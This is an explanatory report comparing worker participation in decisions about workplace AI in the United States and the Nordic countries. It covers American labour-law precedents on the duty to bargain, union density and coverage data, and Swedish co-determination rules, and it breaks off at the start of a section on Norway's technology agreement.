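# Why worker participation in AI development is rare in the United States compared with the Nordic countries

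## What worker participation in AI means, and how the two labour systems differ

Worker participation in AI development means that workers, directly or through representatives, take part in decisions about an AI system that affects their work. The system may plan shifts, score phone calls, screen job applicants or draft text that an employee then corrects. Software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work, or disciplines workers, is called algorithmic management. In the Nordic countries, an employer who plans to introduce an AI system that affects work generally has to discuss it with a union first, under a statute or a collective agreement. Most American employers have no such duty because most American workers have no union. Where workers do have a union, it usually bargains over the consequences of a system that management has already chosen.

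The wider idea is industrial democracy, which means giving employees a share in decisions about how their workplace is run. *Employee voice* (Kenworthy, 2023) introduces it with a parable by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. A man founds a town, pays for its school and cemetery, and governs it as he likes until the residents demand elections, on the principle that "what touches all should be decided by all". The founder answers that he took the risks, that he still owns most of the town, and that everybody moved there knowing the terms. Employers and unions disagree over new technology in much the same way.

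### Stages of an AI system's life

Decisions that matter to workers arise at five stages: choosing the problem, designing the system, buying it, introducing it, and changing it later. Two organisations usually divide these decisions. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, normally the employer, puts it to use.

Managers at a call centre, for example, might want software that scores recorded calls. While they are still deciding which problem to solve, the agents can argue that customers are angry about confusing bills and that scoring staff will not help, and the project may end there. At the design stage, the developer decides what counts as a good call, and an agent could point out that rewarding short calls punishes whoever gets the difficult customers. At purchase, the employer compares finished products, and workers can press for one that explains its scores, or for a contract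 that lets the employer switch features off. By the time the software is introduced, the scoring rule is fixed, but workers can still influence the training, the trial period, and whether a low score can lead to discipline. A year later, the supplier might send an update that also rates the agents' tone of voice, which raises a design question again, quite possibly without a meeting to discuss it.

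A union that wins a ban on disciplining workers based on their software scores has protected its members without changing what the software measures. Much of the disagreement about how far workers influence technology comes from failing to distinguish limits on how software is used from changes to the software itself.

The American government briefly recommended worker involvement across most of this sequence. According to E-AIPOWW's *AI governance under the second Trump administration*, a survey of American policy on AI and work, the Department of Labor advised employers in 2024 to give workers genuine input in the "design, development, testing, training, use, and oversight" of workplace AI. The advice was not binding, and it began at design, after the decision to have a system at all. President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order in January 2025, and the department has since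 signalled that the advice no longer reflects its policy.

### Levels of influence

Workers can have more or less say at any of these stages. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

- Information: the employer tells workers what it plans.
- Consultation: the employer hears their views before deciding, and may then disregard them.
- Negotiation: the employer must bargain with their representatives. Whether it may go ahead if the talks fail depends on the law or agreement in question.
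- Co-decision: the employer cannot go ahead without their consent.

The word co-determination causes confusion because it covers any right of employees to take part in management decisions, from negotiation up to co-decision. Sweden's main statute on the subject, the Co-Determination in the Workplace Act of 1976, ordinarily provides for negotiation rather than the co-decision its title suggests. If the talks fail, the employer makes the final decision, according to the Swedish National Mediation Office.

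Having a right to participate, participating, and changing the system are also three different things. A union may have a right to negotiate but no one with the time or technical knowledge to use it. Its representatives may attend meetings about a product that the supplier then delivers unchanged. Participation without a right is also common, especially in the United States. Kenworthy reports surveys in which about a third of employed Americans said they often take part in decisions that affect them, and about a quarter said they belong to a team or committee on matters such as quality, costs or safety. Kenworthy compares this kind of participation to life under a benevolent dictator because the employer grants it and can take it back.

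### Three groups of workers

"Workers" can mean three sets of people in this debate, and they face different employers.

The largest group is workers who will use an AI system or be managed partly by it, such as nurses, warehouse staff, call-centre agents and civil servants. Their employer, the deployer, often did not help build the system, so even a strong right against the employer may not apply to the supplier.

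Employees of AI companies work much closer to the design of AI, and their demands often go beyond their own working conditions. In early 2025, Google dropped its policy against pursuing technologies likely to cause overall harm. E-AIPOWW quotes a statement in which the president of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public".

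Contracted data workers label images, rate chatbot answers and write examples that models learn from. Their work directly affects how a model behaves, but they follow instructions that someone else wrote, and they often work for an outsourcing firm rather than the developer.

The contrast between the United States and the Nordic countries mainly concerns the first group, because labour law and collective agreements in both places mostly cover the relationship between workers and their own employer.

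### The American system

American private-sector workers acquire bargaining rights one workplace at a time. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, employees who share a workplace or an occupation form a bargaining unit and vote on whether they want a union. If a majority of those voting says yes, the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, certifies the union as the unit's exclusive representative. The union represents everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. The employer must negotiate with it over subjects defined by law and may not bargain with a rival union. If the vote fails, the employer ordinarily has no duty to bargain. Separate federal and state laws cover government employees.

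The legal scholar Kate Andrias, whom E-AIPOWW quotes, calls the result "voluntaristic, decentralized unionism", in which workers negotiate privately with an individual employer, and only where a majority has organised despite resistance. For everyone else, the default is employment that either side can end at will, with broad rights for managers.

In the United States, a union that wants limits on monitoring software usually has to win them from a single employer, whose competitors can still use the same software without limits. A workplace without a union generally has no other body to which the employer must bring its plans for new technology. Many European countries have works councils, which are elected by all employees of a workplace and have rights set by statute. Kenworthy reproduces an international index of these rights, running from zero to three, on which the United States scores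 zero.

### The Nordic system

Nordic bargaining works on two levels. National unions, most of which belong to a few large confederations, negotiate industry-wide agreements with employers' associations. Workplace representatives then negotiate how to apply them. Danes call this "centralised decentralisation", according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for Denmark*. Kjellberg (2025), in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries*, regards this mixture as one reason so many people join unions. He contrasts it with the United States, Britain and Japan, where unions fight for recognition company by company.

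Sweden is the clearest example of how Nordic collective bargaining works. Its three union confederations are LO for manual workers, TCO for mostly white-collar staff and Saco for graduates. According to the Swedish National Mediation Office, around 50 unions and 50 employers' organisations sign some 600 agreements on pay and general conditions. An employer comes under an agreement by joining an association that has signed one or by signing directly with the union, without a vote by the workforce. The agreement then applies to all employees in the jobs it covers, whether or not they belong to the union.

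In Swedish workplaces, the local union, or "club", does two jobs that many other European countries split between a union and a works council. It bargains over the locally set part of pay, and it receives information and negotiates when the employer plans a change. Workers have no other channel, according to *Trade unions*, worker-participation.eu's reference page on Swedish labour relations. *Trade Unions in Norway*, by Alsos and Nergaard, describes a single union channel there too. Where the union has no local presence, workers may have no one on site to speak for them. The Swedish metalworkers' union IF Metall had members in 13,200 workplaces in 2024, but only 1,192 clubs, with union representatives at 3,212 workplaces. If there is no club, union officials from outside the workplace handle the local negotiations. Even so, 80% of Swedish employees told a 2024 European survey that they had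 representatives where they work, compared with an EU average of 53%.

A Swedish collective agreement includes a no-strike obligation, so the local union club ordinarily cannot threaten a strike while it discusses a new system with management, although outsiders tend to assume it can.

### How many workers each system reaches

Union density and bargaining coverage both measure the reach of these systems. Density is the share of employees who belong to a union, while coverage is the share whose terms of employment are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are union members. Coverage is more relevant to the right to participate. In Sweden, for instance, an employer's general duty to negotiate before a significant change is owed mostly to unions with which it has a collective agreement. Density better indicates how many people support the union when it uses that right.

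The American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Swedish density comes from the Swedish National Mediation Office's *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2024*, and Swedish coverage comes from the same agency, cited under its Swedish name, Medlingsinstitutet. The Norwegian figures come from Nergaard's *Organisasjonsgrader, tariffavtaledekning og arbeidskonflikter 2023 og 2024* (2025), which the Norwegian labour ministry funded. For Denmark and Finland, Kjellberg's *Den fackliga organisationsgradens förändringar i de nordiska länderna* (2026) compiles density from the OECD's database, alongside the latest coverage figures.

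| Country | Union density | Bargaining coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.0% (2025) | 11.2% (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Denmark | 60% (2024) | 82% (2023) | Kjellberg; density from the OECD database |
| Finland | 51% (2024) | 89% (2022) | Kjellberg; density from the OECD database |
| Norway | 52% (2024) | 65% (2023) | Nergaard |
| Sweden | 66% (2024) | 88% (2024) | Swedish National Mediation Office; Medlingsinstitutet |

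These figures are approximate, but no choice among the counting methods comes close to closing the gap with the United States. The American survey missed October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown. Danish union density is 60% if the count leaves out retired and unemployed members, as the OECD's does. Kjellberg includes the unemployed and arrives at 67%, or 53% without the "yellow" unions, which compete on price and services and, according to criticism from the main confederations reported by worker-participation.eu, sign no collective agreements. Kjellberg's figure for Sweden is 69%.

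The gap is widest in the private sector. Only 5.9% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, compared with 32.9% in the public sector. The latest private-sector union membership rates in Kjellberg are 38% for Norway, 44% for Finland, 53% for Denmark (older, from 2016) and 64% for Sweden. Even the lowest, Norway's, is more than six times the American rate.

The Nordic countries are also unusual, and their union density is further from the OECD average than that of the United States. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* puts average density at 15% and average coverage at about 34%, although these averages weight countries by their number of employees, so the United States pulls them down. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but not Norway, one cause of high membership is the Ghent system, under which unions run state-subsidised unemployment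 funds. Employees can join the fund without joining the union, and more of them now do, which helps to explain why Finnish density has dropped by 23 percentage points since 2000.

The Nordic countries also reach their coverage in different ways. Finland extends many agreements by law to every employer in an industry. Without extension, private-sector coverage there would be 64% instead of 84%, and Kjellberg takes its widespread use as a sign that Finnish unions struggle to set up branches in many workplaces. Denmark and Sweden do not extend agreements, and their unions rely on the right to strike or blockade employers who refuse to sign. Norway extends only certain provisions, chiefly minimum pay rates, in industries where foreign workers risk poor conditions. Counting those industries would raise Norwegian coverage from 65% to 72%, but the lower figure is more useful here because a minimum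 pay rate does not give workers a say over software.

Some Nordic workers are in a position close to that of American workers. According to Nergaard's figures, slightly more than half of Norway's private-sector employees work for an employer without a collective agreement, and in workplaces with fewer than five staff only 7% have one. Kjellberg notes that a Norwegian blue-collar union must have at least 10% of the relevant workers as members before it can demand an agreement, and that the confederation LO usually waits until it has 40 to 50%. Denmark's union of commercial and clerical employees needs half of the relevant workers as members. Coverage is also low in the industry that includes software, at 55% in Swedish information and communication and 32% in the Norwegian equivalent. Nordic employees of AI developers may therefore have less collective backing than the national averages suggest.

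### Four explanations

There are four current explanations for the difference in participation, and more than one may be right. The legal explanation is that American law leaves most decisions about technology to management, while Nordic statutes and agreements require employers to negotiate before they decide. The power explanation is that Nordic employers take workers' views into account because unions and agreements cover most of the workforce, and that the same statutes would achieve little without that strength. The management explanation is that employers prefer to decide alone because they want speed and control and doubt that participation is worthwhile, and that American employers are freer to act on that preference. The sceptical view is that results differ less than rights do, because Nordic workers have mostly influenced how employers introduce a technology and seldom what the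 technology does.

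## The legal explanation: American law leaves most technology decisions to management

The legal explanation is that American workers seldom take part in decisions about AI because the law seldom requires employers to involve them. Even where workers have a union, the duty to bargain covers only certain decisions, and since 1981 the courts and the National Labor Relations Board have left many investment decisions to management. A union's contract may also waive part of its right to bargain. Non-union employers who set up a staff council risk breaking federal law. The Board was also unable to decide cases for most of 2025.

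### What an employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful topics, called permissive subjects, but the other side can decline to discuss them, and neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on them. The Supreme Court established this distinction in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958).

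An employer planning to change a mandatory subject of bargaining must notify the union, answer relevant requests for information and bargain before acting. It does not have to agree to the union's proposals. If the talks reach an impasse, it may ordinarily go ahead with its final offer, unless a contract in force already settles the matter. A Swedish employer is in much the same position when talks with the union fail. The two countries differ more in which decisions trigger the duty to bargain than in how strong that duty is.

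A union that thinks an employer has skipped this step can file an unfair labour practice charge with the Board. The agency's General Counsel decides which charges to prosecute. An administrative law judge hears the case, the Board's members rule on appeals, and a federal court can review their ruling.

### Fibreboard, First National Maintenance and Otis Elevator

Three decisions largely determine whether adopting AI is a mandatory subject, and none of them involved a computer.

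In 1959 Fibreboard Paper Products told the union at its plant in Emeryville, California, that it would hire a contractor to do the maintenance work. The maintenance workers' union contract was days from expiring, and the company saw no point in negotiating another. The contractor promised to save money by using fewer workers and spending less on benefits and overtime. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first. The company had not invested capital or changed its basic operation. It had replaced its maintenance workers with others who would do the same work in the same plant for less money, and a union can offer concessions on labour costs.

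Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. He argued that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", even if those decisions eliminate jobs. One example he gave was investment in labour-saving machinery. Only two other justices joined his opinion, but it became influential, and employers can now apply the example to AI.

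The Court moved towards Stewart's position in *First National Maintenance* (1981). The company, a cleaning contractor, served a Brooklyn nursing home that reimbursed its labour costs and paid it a weekly fee. When the home refused to raise the fee from $250 back to $500, the company ended the contract and dismissed about 35 workers, who had voted for a union a few months earlier. The company refused to bargain with the union over the decision.

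The majority sorted management decisions by how closely they concern employment. Advertising, finance and product design affect workers only indirectly, so the employer may decide them alone. Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment, so the employer must bargain over them. Closing part of a business is harder to classify because it ends jobs but depends on profitability. The Court required bargaining over such decisions only where the benefit to labour relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. It found that the benefit did not outweigh the burden in this case, because the dispute was over a customer's fee, which the union could not change, and because managers might need speed, flexibility and secrecy. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the test considered only management's interests and that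 unions can sometimes offer concessions that save a business.

A footnote in the majority opinion in *First National Maintenance* left automation to be judged on the facts of each case. The decision therefore did not settle whether employers must bargain over AI, although its reasoning helps employers.

*Otis Elevator* (1984) concerned the company's move of research and development work from Mahwah, New Jersey, to a centre that its parent company ran in East Hartford, Connecticut. Otis made the move without bargaining, and the Board found that Otis had no duty to bargain. Under the leading opinion, an employer must bargain over a decision based on labour costs, but not over one based on a change in the nature or direction of the business, however badly it affects employees. The opinion listed investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions an employer may ordinarily make alone,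 unless labour costs are the main reason for it. Only two of the four members who took part supported this reasoning, and the other two reached the same result for different reasons.

The Board has since adjusted the test, making bargaining easier for employers to avoid in some cases and harder in others. Under *Dubuque Packing* (1991), an employer relocating work need not bargain if it shows that no concession the union could have offered would have changed the decision. Under *Torrington Industries* (1992), however, an employer that merely replaces one set of workers with another, as Fibreboard did, must bargain even if it was not trying to cut labour costs.

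### Why the employer's motive matters for AI

Suppose a call centre replaces a third of its agents with a chatbot. If the chatbot answers the same questions and management wanted to spend less on wages, the union can cite *Fibreboard*. If the company is instead launching a round-the-clock service in thirty languages, its lawyers will argue that it is changing the direction of the business and cite *Otis Elevator*. Many projects have both aims, and the employer holds the documents that would show which mattered more. The law firm Felhaber Larson also expects motive to be decisive, and thinks a decision primarily about labour costs is likely to require bargaining.

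Unions can avoid the problem of motive if they can show that AI is a kind of subcontracting. In *Securing Workers' Futures*, Kyriakoudes argues this for Hollywood writers and actors, because a studio that uses AI for their work gets the same work done without altering the basic scope of its business. Kyriakoudes leaves aside the objection that AI is an investment in technology that substitutes for labour, rather than one source of labour replacing another. That is a large omission, given Stewart's example of labour-saving machinery. But the objection is weaker for AI than for a printing press, because an employer that pays an AI supplier by the task, with little capital outlay, is doing something fairly close to what Fibreboard did.

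The few rulings on automation mostly favour unions. In two cases decided before *First National Maintenance*, the Board required printing businesses to bargain before replacing union workers with machines that did the same job. In *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a cinema chain should have bargained before eliminating its projectionists' jobs. The chain blamed new technology, but it had installed the equipment years earlier, and the court concluded that the chain wanted to save on wages.

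Unions have a stronger claim to bargain over software that monitors or grades employees, because it can lead to discipline and so resembles a work rule. The Board treated hidden cameras as a mandatory subject of bargaining in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997). In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), it applied the duty to bargain to cameras in a waste company's trucks. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one dissenting member complained that the majority expected the company to bargain over buying the cameras and installing them across a fleet of 400 trucks, although union members drove only five or six.

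| What the employer does | Nearest precedent | Duty to bargain over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Installs software that monitors or grades staff and can lead to discipline | *Colgate-Palmolive*, *Endurance* | Probably |
| Uses AI to do the same work for less and lays off staff | *Fibreboard*, *Regal Cinemas* | Probably, unless a court treats AI as labour-saving machinery |
| Adopts AI to offer a new service or reorganise the business | *First National Maintenance*, *Otis Elevator* | Probably not |
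| Decides what its own AI product will do | *First National Maintenance*, on product design | Generally not |

The last row matters for employees of AI developers. If Google's staff had a certified union, they could demand bargaining over software that ranks their own performance. But management could still refuse to discuss what Google's models do for customers or for an army, because that is product design.

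### Why bargaining over effects comes too late

An employer with no duty to bargain over a decision must usually still bargain over its effects, such as severance pay, retraining, transfers and the order of layoffs. The Court in *First National Maintenance* required this bargaining to take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". In practice, the employer may by then have signed with a supplier and set a launch date.

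A case unrelated to AI, decided by an NLRB judge (NLRB, 2025), illustrates the sequence. A union asked an employer to delay a reorganisation until they had bargained over its impact. The employer refused to delay but agreed to discuss the effects. Bloomberg Law's *First NLRB Judge Ruling in Nearly Two Months Goes to Art College* (2025) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the judge dismissed the charges against a Los Angeles-area art college because it had given the union the required chance to bargain.

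Felhaber Larson says that unions have very little leverage in effects bargaining. An employer that skips it also risks little, because the Board's usual remedy, which dates from *Transmarine Navigation* (1968), is an order to bargain plus limited back pay, normally at least two weeks' worth. A call-centre union could use effects bargaining to win a grace period before low scores count, but the employer would not have to reopen the question of what the software scores.

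### Contracts that waive the right

Many collective agreements contain a management-rights clause, which lists things the employer may do without further bargaining. A typical clause lets the employer "introduce new methods and equipment." Whether that wording covers AI depends on how specific a union's waiver of its right to bargain has to be, and the Board has changed its standard twice since 2019.

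Under the "contract coverage" test, which the Board adopted in *MV Transportation* (2019), general contract wording can let an employer make a change without bargaining if the change falls within the wording's scope. *Endurance* restored the older rule that a union gives up its right to bargain only through a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. According to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, the agency had followed that rule for more than 70 years before 2019. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warned employers that broad clauses would probably no longer protect them, even clauses negotiated while the looser test applied.

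The stricter rule is not secure. Jackson Lewis' *Uphill Battle for Employer Unilateral Changes* points out that it conflicts with the standards of several federal appeals courts, so an employer that loses before the Board may win on appeal. The Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked for a return to the contract coverage test, according to the law firm Benesch. A union negotiating a multiyear contract cannot know which test will apply when the employer buys its next system.

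Two other decisions bear on software that changes often. In *Wendt* (2023), the Board held that an employer may not defend discretionary changes as "past practice" while it negotiates a first contract or is between contracts, and that practices from before the union arrived never count. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers’ Duty to Bargain* (2023) explains that *Tecnocap*, decided the same day, bars an employer from relying on changes it made under a management-rights clause once the contract has expired. On this reasoning, a company that has always updated its monitoring tools at its own discretion could not cite that practice against a newly certified union.

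### The ban on employer-run committees

Workers without a union might still be heard through a staff committee, as employees in other parts of Europe are through works councils. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act restricts such committees by barring employers from dominating or supporting a "labor organization". That term includes any committee in which employees participate and which exists, even partly, to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. Congress had in mind the company unions of the 1920s and 1930s, which employers founded and paid for, often to keep independent unions out.

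The leading modern case began at Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana, with about 200 employees and no union. The company changed its attendance policy and replaced scheduled pay rises with lump sums, and 68 employees signed a petition in protest. In January 1989 management responded with five "action committees" on absenteeism, smoking, communication, pay progression and the attendance bonus. It chose the topics, put managers on the committees and paid employees for their time on them. When the Teamsters union asked for recognition the next month, the company told employees that it could not continue the committees until after the union election. In *Electromation* (1992) the Board found that the committees were labour organisations that the employer dominated, and ordered the company to disband them. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1994.

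A committee on workplace AI would run into the same problem if staff representatives made proposals about monitoring or scheduling and managers responded to them. An employer may still collect individual suggestions or hold brainstorming sessions. It may also give a committee real power to decide, as the Board accepted in *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001). A non-union company can therefore safely let a committee of workers make the final decision on some matters, but takes a legal risk if it only consults the committee.

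Congress tried to relax the ban with the Teamwork for Employees and Managers Act (TEAM Act). It would have let employers set up joint committees on quality, productivity, safety and similar matters if the committees did not negotiate collective agreements. Both houses passed the bill, but President Clinton vetoed it in July 1996.

Supporters of the bill argued that the ban, written against the company unions of the 1930s, deprives most private-sector workers of the only collective voice they are likely to get. Opponents replied that a committee cannot press an unwelcome point if management picked its agenda and can abolish it, and that such committees may mainly persuade workers that they do not need a union. Electromation's history partly supports both sides. Its committees took up employees' real complaints, but they stopped meeting once employees sought independent representation.

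The ban probably accounts for little of the gap with the Nordic countries. Surveys in Kenworthy show that many American employers already run staff teams and committees despite it, and Swedish and Norwegian workers are heard through their unions rather than through councils of this kind. Repealing section 8(a)(2) would allow American employers to consult a committee about AI without requiring them to do so.

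### The Labor Board in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 President Trump dismissed Jennifer Abruzzo, the Board's General Counsel, and Gwynne Wilcox, one of its members. Wilcox's dismissal left the Board with two members, one short of a quorum. Courts reinstated her twice, but Chief Justice John Roberts put the second reinstatement on hold in April, according to Whitbread's *Labor Organizing and AI*. An acting General Counsel withdrew a memorandum on how electronic monitoring and algorithmic management can interfere with workers' rights under the Act.

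The National Labor Relations Board had no quorum for 345 days, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Board's regional offices kept handling charges and elections, but a 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 closed almost the whole agency. *National Labor Relations Board Agency Breakdown* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration, reports a backlog of 500 cases in October 2025.

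The Board has also been dismissing a larger share of the charges that unions file against employers. Between January 2025 and late April 2026, it dismissed 34.7% of them, 14.2 percentage points more than in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress. These figures exclude charges that unions withdrew. Campbell (2026), in *NLRB Dismissals Surge As Agency Tackles Backlog*, links the increase to the agency's effort to clear old cases, so some of it may reflect haste rather than a tougher stance toward unions.

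The restored Board still enforces the basic duty to bargain. In February 2026 it found that GE Appliances had acted unlawfully by raising some employees' contractual pay without the union's consent, according to an NLRB summary (2026). However, *NLRB Attys Drop Push For Refusal-To-Bargain Payouts* (Brill, 2026) reported in March that prosecutors had stopped seeking compensation for workers whose employer refuses to bargain with their union.

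More changes to the rules are likely. The Board traditionally reverses a precedent only with three votes, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 29* (2025), and the Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted a review of union-friendly decisions from the Biden years. The first reversal, reported in Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, came in September and concerned discipline for outbursts rather than the duty to bargain.

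### The charge against Llama Productions

One dispute might have produced a ruling on AI. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI-generated version of the voice of James Earl Jones, the late actor who made the part famous. The employer had the approval of Jones's estate, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Dark Side of Labor Law*. It had not bargained with SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, whose members had previously imitated Vader's voice in games.

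On 19 May the union filed a charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that the company used AI-generated voices "to replace bargaining unit work" without notice or an opportunity to bargain. SAG-AFTRA publicly welcomed digital replicas used with the consent of performers or their estates, but insisted on its right to negotiate terms when the replicas displace other members' work.

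The facts favored the union because a machine was doing a job that people had done before, for the same product, much as the contractor did in *Fibreboard*. Epic could have answered that a character able to converse with millions of players is a new product that no human actor could supply. The Board never had to decide, because the union reportedly withdrew the charge by the end of July. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) is the only available account of the withdrawal, and it relies on social-media posts that neither side had confirmed. It also reports that the union had ratified a new video game agreement earlier that month, with rules on consent and disclosure for AI.

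No ruling settles whether an employer must bargain before adopting AI. Felhaber Larson notes that the Board has not ruled definitively even on layoffs that AI causes. Unions also have reason not to seek a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Labor Board Has Unions Shelving Complaints* describes unions holding back cases, and student organisers at Grinnell College withdrawing a petition, for fear of creating a bad precedent. A union with a good argument about AI could well hold back for the same reason.

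### Proposals to widen the duty

States can do little to help private-sector unions bargain over technology, because federal labour law overrides state rules on what employers and unions must bargain over. States do set the rules for their own public employees, and a 2002 Washington State law forbids some state employers from bargaining over the use of technology. House Bill 1622 would have removed that ban for AI and required public employers to bargain over the decision to adopt or modify it when it affects wages, hours or working conditions, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1622*.

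April Sims, president of Washington state's labour council, told a state task force that agencies already have to bargain over changes to working conditions, but that without a bill requiring union talks over government use of AI, "that bargaining happens after implementation". Business groups and city officials answered that the bill would tip the balance too far towards workers and could delay innovation, according to Spokane Public Radio's *WA Legislature to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025). The bill failed in 2025 and again in February 2026. The Association of Washington Cities' *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026) lists both technology companies and public employers among its opponents. Other state bills on AI at work tend to deal with audits, warnings and discrimination, without giving workers a say in decisions about the technology.

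For private employers, the Board or the courts could widen the duty to bargain without new legislation by treating AI as a form of subcontracting. Another proposal would presume that an employer must bargain whenever AI directly causes layoffs, unless the employer can show that labour costs played no part. Unions would then not have to prove a motive they cannot see, but the rule would not cover systems that change jobs without ending them.

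The bills with the most support would make it easier to organise or reach a contract but do less to change what the contract can cover. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2026, would require employers to start bargaining within ten days of a new union's written request (Clark, 2026, *New House Bill Proposes Changes to Initial Union Bargaining Process*). In November the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommended the PRO Act, a broader bill to strengthen bargaining, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed bargaining by industry. Even a duty to bargain over every AI system would now cover only about one in nine American employees, the share with a union contract.

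### Why some American unions bargain over AI anyway

The law is not the whole cause, because some American unions have done much more than negotiate to soften AI's effects. In 2023 about 171,000 film and television writers and actors went on strike, by Kyriakoudes's count, with AI among their main grievances. Congress did not change bargaining law after the strikes, and in June 2026 the actors ratified another agreement that builds on the AI terms of the last one. Adamson (2026), in *June 7, 2026*, citing the Associated Press, describes the talks as relatively "drama-free".

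When a contract comes up for renewal, the Act allows a union to demand limits on AI as part of pay, job security or working conditions, and to strike for them. The employer can also agree to discuss subjects it could have refused to bargain over. Legal uncertainty may also help unions. Whitbread, whose law firm represents employers, advises unionised companies to be ready to bargain over AI tools that could materially affect working conditions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), weak federal oversight of AI is pushing unions to seek safeguards in their contracts.

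The legal explanation also cannot account for differences among private-sector workers covered by the same Act. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that the sectors where contract terms on these tools were most common were not the ones where workers reported the most exposure to them. Actors and warehouse workers have the same statutory right to bargain, but actors have an established union that can shut down a film set.

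The law does explain why American and Nordic unions start from different positions. An American union often has to use contract talks to win the early consultation on new technology that a Nordic union already has. It does so by making concessions on pay or threatening to strike, and then has to defend what it won each time the contract expires.

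## What Nordic law and agreements require before new technology is introduced

Nordic employers generally have to discuss a significant new system with workers' representatives before deciding on it. This duty applies regardless of the employer's motive, which can decide the outcome of an American case. Nordic unions are consulted earlier than American ones, on more kinds of decisions and with better information. If the talks fail, however, the employer can nearly always go ahead.

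### When a Swedish employer must negotiate

Sweden's central rule is section 11 of the *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976). It requires an employer to negotiate with the union with which it has a collective agreement before deciding on a significant change in its activities or in the working or employment conditions of that union's members. The employer must start these talks, known in Sweden as primary negotiation, so the union does not need to find out about a plan and object to it.

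The phrase "changes in its activities" covers decisions that American law has mostly left to management since *First National Maintenance*. For example, a Swedish software company would ordinarily have to negotiate before dropping its payroll product and building a hiring chatbot. The Act exempts the aims and focus of scientific and other non-profit work, so a non-profit AI institute could choose its research programme without negotiating.

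Section 12 covers smaller decisions. If the union asks for talks on a decision that concerns one of its members, the employer must hold them before it decides or acts. Employers can act first only for "extraordinary cause" under section 11, or for the less demanding "special cause" under section 12. The Act does not define a significant change, so when software grows through updates, each update may look too small for section 11. The union then has to notice the update and ask for talks under section 12.

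Unions without a collective agreement have weaker rights. Under section 10, any union with a member at the workplace can ask to negotiate about that member's relationship with the employer. Section 13 gives a union without an agreement the right to negotiate before a decision only when the matter specifically concerns a member's working conditions. An employer with no collective agreement at all must also negotiate with every affected union over redundancies and transfers of the business. A union without an agreement could probably demand talks about software that singles out its member, but it would have a weaker case for talks about a system that covers the whole workforce.

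The Act also helps unions prepare. Section 19 requires an employer with a collective agreement to report regularly to the union on production, finances and personnel policy. The employer must also let the union examine accounts and other documents that the union needs to protect its members' common interests. A union that follows these reports may learn of a plan to automate scheduling well before formal talks begin. The employer can demand confidentiality, and if the union refuses, the employer has ten days after their talks on confidentiality end to take the question to court.

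### What happens when the talks fail

The employer first negotiates with the local union. If they don't reach an agreement, the union can require a second round between the employer and the national union. Both sides must attend and, where necessary, make a reasoned proposal. A party that has met these obligations can end the talks by written notice, and the employer is then free to decide.

An employer that skips the talks owes damages. When setting the amount, courts may consider more than financial loss, such as the union's interest in seeing the employer follow the law. But the decision remains valid under the Act, so the employer can keep the software after paying damages.

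Unions can veto one kind of decision, the use of outside workers. Under section 38, an employer must negotiate before it lets a non-employee do work that the collective agreement covers. The national union can then block the plan if it has grounds to believe the plan would break the law, the agreement or accepted practice in the industry. There are exceptions for short-term and specialist work, but they do not cover hired agency staff, and the grounds for a veto are narrower in public procurement. The veto applies only to work given to people, so it does not stop an employer from giving the same work to a machine. A Swedish AI company might face a veto if it planned to hire outside contractors to label its data, but it would only have to negotiate if it planned to replace its own labellers with a model.

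Section 32 encourages employers and unions to go further by signing separate co-determination agreements, which may hand decisions to employee representatives or a joint committee. If they later disagree about what such an agreement means, the union's interpretation generally applies until a court rules. Section 44 also makes an exception to the no-strike obligation. If a union asks for co-determination rules during pay talks and the resulting agreement does not expressly deal with them, the union may later strike to get those rules. For example, it could strike for a joint committee with the final say over scheduling software, but it ordinarily could not strike to stop a single purchase.

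Collective agreements may also replace much of the statutory procedure. In the private sector, the 1982 Development Agreement lets companies and local unions handle changes in joint committees instead of through formal negotiations.

### Norway's technology agreement

Norway regulates workplace technology more specifically than Sweden, mainly through basic agreements, which set the ground rules for relations between unions and employers. The most important one is between LO, Norway's largest union confederation (separate from the Swedish LO), and NHO, the main organisation of private employers.

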